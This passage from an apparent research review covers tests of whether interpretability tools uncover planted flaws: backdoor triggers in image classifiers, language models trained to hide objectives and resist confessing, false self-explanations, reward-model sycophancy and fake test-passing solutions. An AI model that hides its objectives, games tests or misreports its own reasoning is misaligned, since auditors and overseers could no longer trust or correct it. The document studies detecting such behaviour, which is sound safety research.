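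The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with two reference maps. The simple map put all the relevance on the background. The weighted map was the simple map weighted by the method's own heatmap for the background alone. Similarity to the weighted map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the researchers concluded that the methods could reveal the cue. But the weighted map comes partly from the method being tested, and the method that scored 0.98 against it scored only 0.075 against the simple map. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the simple map, which is weaker support for the same conclusion.

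Heatmaps were less useful for a second planted fault, wrong labels on 10 per cent of the training images. The heatmaps for these images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling networks that identify dog breeds. Participants rated each network from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). For a network that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound network. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some recommended the network anyway. Participants rejected other faulty networks more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, but a network that uses a shortcut may still predict the right breeds.

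Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the analyst doesn't know the planted cue. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of images in sets of hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the cue to pictures it had assigned to other classes changed its label to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound only if this happened no more than 10 per cent of the time.

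The table shows how similar the heatmaps were for hand X-rays and the hospital tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network with the tag in the picture, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network with the tag in the picture, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
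| Flawed network against sound network, no tag in the picture | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Someone who suspects that a network relies on the tag and looks at a picture containing it will probably see the tag highlighted. But the heatmaps for the unflawed network highlighted the tag almost as much, although that network ignored it, so the same person could easily conclude that the unflawed network relies on the tag.

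The last row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this engineer. Three of the methods did produce different heatmaps for the two networks, since a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But an engineer with only the flawed network has nothing to compare it with, and a heatmap can't point to a tag that isn't in the picture. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

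The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, is a concept method. The analyst supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV estimates how strongly a class score depends on it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for flawed and sound networks were too similar to reveal the problem. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It ranked images with the cue highly, but only if the analyst chose a test image that contained the cue.

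In a study with 200 people, the researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median recommendation on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, uninformed | Flawed network, uninformed | Sound network, informed | Flawed network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
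| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed people who saw TCAV results rejected the flawed network. Heatmaps and TCAV made both groups more doubtful about the flawed network than about the sound one, so they had some use. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and is unlikely to stop a company from using the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores*, a paper from the same year, is more optimistic, and its full title includes the claim that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown cues.

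### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

Feature visualisation uses an optimiser to make its own images, so in principle it could reveal a flaw that none of the available photographs would trigger. A heatmap cannot do this because it needs a picture that contains the cue. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this idea by planting 12 trojans (learned links between a trigger and a wrong label) in a ResNet-50.

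| Kind of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Small picture pasted into the image | Smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Whole image redrawn in a certain style | Jaguar pattern gives "vizsla" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Object already in the photograph | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

There were four trojans of each kind. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any image, and the other half worked only on images of one class, such as a strawberry patch that made the network label red wolves as geese. To plant each patch or style trojan, the researchers altered about one training image in 3,000. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

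The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods, giving them an unrealistic advantage by supplying images that already contained the patches. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's position and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and measures the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. A faithful heatmap might score lower if it highlights only the part of the patch that the network used, but it should still do better than an edge detector.

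Next, the researchers tested nine methods that generate or search for images likely to cause the wrong label. Four were forms of feature visualisation. Others optimised patches to fool the network, and one was the automatic search of natural images that Casper had used earlier to find copy-and-paste attacks.

Two of the feature visualisation methods resembled the Labrador explanation because they combined a measured contribution with feature pictures. The researchers doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, measured the effect on the wrong label's score, and made pictures of the ten neurons that raised it most. Both methods worked less well than pictures of the output unit for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the selected neurons represented things unrelated to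 it.

How the optimiser represented the image also mattered. Adjusting spatial frequencies, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had done in 2017, did not work. When a small auxiliary network generated the image instead, visualisations of the output unit were among the most useful in the benchmark.

To test the methods, the researchers recruited 1,000 people. Nine groups of 100 each saw the images from a different method, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No single method raised accuracy above 50 per cent, and none helped people find the style triggers. Combining all the methods gave the best result, but not by a significant margin. The researchers also had CLIP match the images to the options, and it did worse than people.

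A real audit would be harder in at least two ways. The methods in the benchmark started from the wrong label that the trigger produced, and the participants saw the correct trigger among their options. An engineer looking for an unknown flaw would have neither that label nor a list of options that included the correct trigger.

A follow-up competition included a stricter test. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four additional natural triggers that the organisers kept secret until the competition ended. Entrants had to name them without a list of options. Of the five entries, two identified all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified three and one identified only the spoon. One of the two entries that identified all four, an improved patch generator, also beat the previous best result of 49 per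 cent on the original 12 trojans, although style triggers remained hard to identify.

This is good evidence that the tools can reveal flaws unknown to their users. But both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with one without trojans. TextCAVs, for example, listed concepts that affected the altered network more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet classifier. If a network learns a watermark shortcut from its training photographs, other networks trained on the same photographs may have learned it too, so such a comparison could miss it.

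### Blind audits of language models

An analyst can question a language model directly, so tools that examine its activations are worth using only if they reveal more than questioning does.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the three teams' success to inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, but notes that this was one of several techniques.

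The same study also used simpler techniques, such as having the model continue raw text or write the user's next message. Either may reveal what the model hides when answering as an assistant, so the overall success rate doesn't show how much the internal features added. The same teams can't repeat the audit without the features, because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit with different tools. They planted 14 behaviours in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Some learned the behaviour from conversations that showed it and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained every model, by one of two methods, to resist confessing. The agent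 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour after each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. Its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Similar tools that generated user messages or the openings of answers reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. None of these tools required access to the target's activations.

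The five internal tools helped with some models but not others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and by 3.8 points for the others. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

The autoencoder's features did help in one case. The agent discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features suggested asking about AI policy. But generating passages for the model to continue worked in 15 of 16. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming, a relevant clue, but the agent still failed to discover that the model wrote fake solutions to pass tests.

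A newer internal tool, described in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), did much better. It steers a model's activations towards honesty while the model answers. With this tool, the agent found 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours in the document-trained models, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without steering. Internal access can therefore be very useful, but its advantage over questioning is small or absent here, because the best questioning tool in AuditBench had already reached 83 to 87 per cent on these models. Steering also makes the model reveal its behaviour without explaining which features produce it.

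### When the model's own explanation is false

Questioning a model should work less well if it gives misleading answers about itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. To control how the models explained their decisions, they trained some to explain the true rule and some to explain a false rule based on other facts. The rest learned no explanation.

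An AI analyst saw ten decisions by each model, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the analyst's accuracy.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
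| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse features chosen by gradient, with descriptions | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it had learned to tell the truth, but was slightly worse than no help when it had learned a false explanation. The two attribution methods that scored the ten facts directly helped in all three conditions. Relevance patching, the better of the two, was most useful for identifying which facts the rule used. Working out exact thresholds, such as how high a risk had to be, remained difficult.

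The method in the fifth row is the closest equivalent in a language model to the Labrador explanation. It uses attribution to select internal features and then describes them in words, but it did no better than the ten decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues found that scores from sparse features were no better than chance at separating facts in the rule from other facts, while scores from the successful attribution methods separated them well. The features apparently represented what the model was reading, but not which parts of it affected the decision.

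This is only one way to turn features into an explanation, and the models had just 2 billion parameters. But when the researchers ran an automated search through 78 variations, including other uses of sparse features, accuracy improved by only 1 to 2 points over relevance patching.

### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted flaws may be unlike those networks pick up in ordinary training. Researchers choose a flaw because it is easy to describe, then train the network to have it. Casper and colleagues accept that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and may be much easier to find than real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern, and add that their agent might find a genuine problem in the original model that the test would not count because nobody planted it.

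Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a flaw affects how easy it is to find. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that examine a model's internals still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. No method consistently produced the models that were easiest to audit. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to find. Training a second model on the first model's answers usually made the quirk much harder to find in the second model. A benchmark that plants flaws in only one way could therefore make a tool look much better than it is.

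Planting a flaw can also damage the model, which makes the flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by a different method and restored much of the general ability they had lost. The models whose ability improved most also tended to have rules that became easier to recover with the logit lens, a tool that translates a layer's activations into words. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.76 with how clearly this tool revealed the quirk.

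These correlations don't prove that the damage hid the flaws, but they complicate Zhong and colleagues' argument that a tool that fails on simple planted rules is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That would follow if planting flaws only made them easier to find. If it also damages the model, some tools may have failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an undamaged model. Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by averaging the altered model's weights with the original's, though this also weakens the planted behaviour.

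The most direct evidence comes from mistakes that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched thousands of real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 described the range of a short function wrongly in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

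They then asked an AI analyst to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. The analyst saw the conversation, and in some runs could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of planted flaws, but none improved the predictions for either of the two main models tested. Using other analysts and searching overnight for better prompts and settings made no difference.

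Karvonen and colleagues think the reason is that a planted flaw often shows up in the activations even when the conversation is unrelated to it. To find a secret word that a model has learned to hide, for example, an analyst can look for concepts that are active but absent from the text. A natural mistake usually comes from something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so finding that in the activations isn't surprising. The tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

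This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to generalise from successful audits of planted flaws, although the two kinds of test also involve different tasks. Karvonen and colleagues' analyst had to judge a specific edit, whereas an auditor usually has to come up with the hypothesis. The analyst's tools could also only read activations, because the researchers excluded steering and other interventions that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the analyst was supposed to predict.

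## Tracing a language model's answer through its features

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested could describe what was active inside a language model, but rarely identified which active feature caused its answer. An attribution graph is meant to show this by diagramming features and their estimated effects on one another for a single prompt and answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an influential version in March 2025. The researchers included Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who had worked on the explanations of GoogLeNet. The method has the same structure as those explanations, but uses sparse features instead of channels, text examples and written labels instead of pictures, and links between features instead of channel attributions.

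### Sparse features instead of channels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, in which attention moves information between tokens and MLP layers process the information at each token. An MLP's neurons are the nearest equivalent of GoogLeNet's channels, but many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

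In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder, a network that uses sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder to approximate the MLPs' outputs. An autoencoder reproduces the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, which lets researchers follow one feature's effect on another through the layer. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

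If xᵏ is the model's internal state at layer k, the features there have activations

aᵏ = JumpReLU(Eᵏxᵏ),

where Eᵏ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder predicts the MLP output of layer m by adding up contributions from all layers up to m:

ŷᵐ = D¹ᵐa¹ + D²ᵐa² + … + Dᵐᵐaᵐ.

Each D is another table of learned weights. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

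People label a feature by reading passages that activate it to different degrees and checking which tokens it makes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues checked some of these labels for two-digit addition by recording each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems, and found that they had made many mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, based on what followed in the text examples, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as harmful requests, are presumably less accurate, and nobody can check them against a complete list of cases.

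### The replacement model and its errors

When the transcoder replaces the MLPs, the resulting "replacement model" often gives a different answer from the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest predictions. The 50 per cent figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error (21.7 per cent, against 11.5 per cent).

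To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error node adds 0.8. They also hold the attention patterns and the divisors that keep activations to a standard scale at the values they had in the original model on that prompt. They call the result a local replacement model, and its output matches the original's exactly.

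This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes guarantee a match however poor the transcoder is. Nobody can interpret what the error nodes contain. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

### How a link gets its weight

Once attention is fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input to later features. The weight of the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

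A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the change in the target's input for each unit of that activation. This is activation times gradient again, but here the path between the two features is linear, so the links add up exactly to the target's input. In an invented example, four links lead to a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Link weight |
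|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Total input to "say Austin" | | | 4.0 |

If the threshold is 1, the "say Austin" feature is active at 4.0. Ablating the "Texas" feature would lower it to 2.0.

A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the method prunes it. It first converts the links into each node to shares of their total size, ignoring signs. In the example, "Texas" has a share of 50 per cent and "Dallas" 12.5 per cent. But "Dallas" also acts through "Texas". If it provides 80 per cent of the input to "Texas", its total influence is 12.5 + 0.8 × 50, or 52.5 per cent. For the whole graph, with the shares in a table S, the influence along paths of every length is

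S + S² + S³ + ….

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the links responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes it accounts for. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while a looser threshold raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes, which made the graph harder to read.

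People then combine similar features into groups called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. For GoogLeNet, an algorithm had formed the groups.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

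The simplified graph contains both routes:

- Features for "Dallas", with some help from "state", activate features for Texas.
- Features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features together make "Austin" more likely, both directly and through "say Austin" features.
- A weaker shortcut leads from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

The group labels leave out much of what the features respond to. One feature in the Texas group responds to law and government in Texas. One in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues put it there because it promotes the token "Austin". They grouped features by whichever aspect mattered for this prompt, so they needed to know the prompt and its answer first. This is a reasonable way to describe a feature's role, but it also makes it easier to fit a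 false story to the answer. They reduced this risk by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

The researchers suppressed two groups of features in Haiku itself, setting each feature to −2 times its normal activation, and both results fit the graph. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals, most often Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent). Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

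In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced the state. They gave Haiku the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. They did the same with features from prompts about other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results.

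| Features activated in place of Texas | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | | Austin | 98% |
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is better evidence than the baseball and whale example. The researchers changed the internal feature that was supposed to matter, and they predicted one particular word out of the thousands a language model can produce. General damage to the model would be unlikely to make it answer "Sacramento", and so would a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

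The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on Texas, because the interventions were so strong. In the invented example, setting the "Texas" activation to −2 times its value changes its contribution from 2 to −4. The total input to "say Austin" falls from 4 to −2, which turns that feature off. Setting "Texas" to zero would leave "say Austin" half as active as before. The shortcut from Dallas could therefore matter more in normal use than the swap suggests. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose intervention strengths by trial and error, and that setting features to zero often changes the output too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

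Another check would be to ask the model for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the California features represent the state, activating them should produce "Los Angeles". If the model still answered "Sacramento", it would be more accurate to say that the features promote that word.

### Predictions that could have failed

Some effects in these experiments had to agree with the graph. The researchers held the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and kept attention fixed. Within those layers, a feature's direct effect on another is the same linear effect that the graph was built from, so measuring it does not test the graph. Only later effects and the model's answer can contradict the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the answer as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect,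 which makes the size of an effect less informative than its direction.

In an arithmetic example, an explanation that fit one intervention failed on another. For 36 + 59, the graph had separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns. The evidence for two separate routes is stronger, because suppressing a last-digit feature left the features for approximate size mostly intact.

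The method has also led researchers to an explanation they had not set out to find. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku wrote rhyming poetry, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise each line and choose a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". In a related test, steering the model towards the word "green" worked only at the line break. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

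### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, which the researchers call a biased sample, and they say even these describe only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result is therefore evidence that Haiku can reason in two steps, but not that the method would explain a new prompt.

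Many failures come from fixing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Earlier research on small transformers had already explained this behaviour, called induction, in which attention finds the previous "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The graph for Haiku shows only that an earlier "Sally" led to the answer, not how attention found it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

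The transcoder fails on other prompts. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. A graph of active features also leaves out inactive ones, even when the answer depends on their being off. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and famous names such as Michael Jordan suppress them.

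Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts with the research model. They ablated every feature in each graph and measured the effects on later features in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence estimated from the graph, so the graphs predict individual effects fairly well. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so an explanation with few steps is more trustworthy than one with many.

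### Tests that stay inside the replacement

A replacement model can fit its training data perfectly and still work differently from the original. Suppose two signals, p and q, always appear together in the training text, and the original MLP outputs p but the transcoder has learned to output q.

| Change | Output of the original | Output of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None, both signals present | 1 | 1 |
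| Remove p | 0 | 1 |
| Remove q | 1 | 0 |

The transcoder makes no errors in training, so the error nodes are zero and don't reveal the difference. An analyst who removes q from the replacement sees the output fall and concludes that q caused the answer, which is true of the replacement but not the original. The coin and the wall in CoinRun were a similar pair of signals.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced features in Gemma 3, a model that accepts both images and text, and studied cases such as a hallucinated sixth finger. They say that changing the features proves the circuits causal, but they ran all their experiments on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. Their results may well hold for the original Gemma 3 too, but someone would have to repeat the interventions on it to find out.

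Making graphs easier to read can increase this risk. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, a graph from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. Its graph also left out the way features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other in the first graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this strengthening happens in the original model, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

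### Wider use and known mechanisms

Other researchers can now make such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for open models, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) added tools for training cross-layer transcoders. The team trained one for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight processors. They report a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that most of the influence on the output travels from the prompt through features without passing through error nodes. They found that training directly for a better score gave unstable and noisy results. Their graphs still treat attention as fixed.

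Draye and colleagues say there are still few published uses of cross-layer transcoders. One is a replication of the "greater-than" mechanism, which helps a model complete a span of years with a later year. Known mechanisms make useful tests because the expected result comes from a different method. The addition graphs broadly agreed with earlier research that found similar rules of thumb in individual neurons, but the graph for Aunt Sally failed a test of this kind. Even when the results agree, researchers may have recognised the expected mechanism because they were looking for it.

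One reader discussing Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* hoped to see the method tried in settings with more outside validation, such as difficult auditing games. In the blind tests in *Pando*, circuit tracing was little or no help.

### Blind tests in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the method to FLUX.1, a text-to-image network, and tested it more strictly. FLUX.1 starts with noise and turns it into a picture over several steps. When the researchers changed a feature, a transcoder replaced only the MLP containing it, and the rest of the original network ran normally. They judged the effect on the finished picture, so the change had to pass through dozens of original layers that the graphs didn't describe.

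They inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. For ten experiments, people compared pictures made with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which, and chose from a fixed list of answers.

In one experiment, the graph for a cat feature contained a text feature that was active on the word "dog" and had negative links to cat features. Mazur and colleagues predicted that turning a dog into a cat would require changing both this text feature and the dog features. Inverting the text feature alone produced no cats in 36 pictures, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one. Changing both produced a cat in 36.1 per cent. As the researchers point out, the combined test also used different intervention strengths than the separate tests, so the text feature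 may not account for the whole difference.

The researchers also compared the graph with simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for white. The graph for a feature that detects red regions showed that text features for "stop sign" strengthened it and features for "white" weakened it. The researchers inverted the red feature together with three others, which they chose in different ways. One person judged the pictures blind, 30 for each of eight prompts.

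| Features inverted | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Choosing features with the graph scored 5.4 points higher than choosing features that tend to be active together, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Without that comparison, in the fifth row, the graph would look much more useful than it was. Its clearer benefit was that it destroyed the object less often, though it still destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures for one prompt that asked for a blue strawberry.

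The researchers set these features to −80 times their normal activation, so the experiment shows that the features can control colour but provides little evidence of how much they normally contribute. The graphs are also incomplete. For image features, the features left after pruning accounted for only 46 per cent of the input the graph was meant to explain, and error nodes accounted for 30 per cent.

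### Attribution scores and measured effects

Other attribution methods can also rank sparse features, but their scores may not match the features' effects. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of activation times gradient on GPT-2 Small, using sentences from film reviews. They trained a small classifier to label sentences as positive or negative from the model's sparse features, and used each method to score the features' contributions to the classifier's decisions. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful".

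The three methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed less with the size of the measured effects, with correlations of 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for the third method. None reliably predicted whether a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful". Agreement among several attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that their explanation is faithful.

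The comparison is partly unfair to the methods, because they explained the added classifier rather than GPT-2's own choice of words, and the two could use the same features differently. The experiment is therefore evidence against using a classifier's attributions to explain the model, but it doesn't test attribution graphs, which trace the model's own output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in known ways. After they added a clause expressing a sentiment, the attribution scores ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79 per cent of the time. After they removed the only sentiment word, the scores did so 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. The methods were better at detecting features that had appeared than features that had disappeared. Graphs that show only active features share this weakness.

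### Labels that score well without being read

With millions of features, researchers need AI models to write and check the features' labels. In one common check, called fuzzing, a model reads a label and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that much simpler rules can do very well on this test.

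Neuronpedia's stored examples for GPT-2 Small are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation. The ninth token is therefore almost always marked in passages where the feature is active, and almost never in passages where it is inactive. Chen tried answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the label or the text. Over 500 random features, this rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the AI models that had read the labels.

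Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in inactive passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage would no longer be significant. But a rule that only counted the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969.

The AI models may not have used this shortcut. Only 16 passages for each model could distinguish reading the label from following the ninth token, and in these the models rarely followed the token. Chen's result shows that a scorer could get a high score on these passages without the labels, so a high score doesn't establish that the labels are good, though the result doesn't show that they are bad either.

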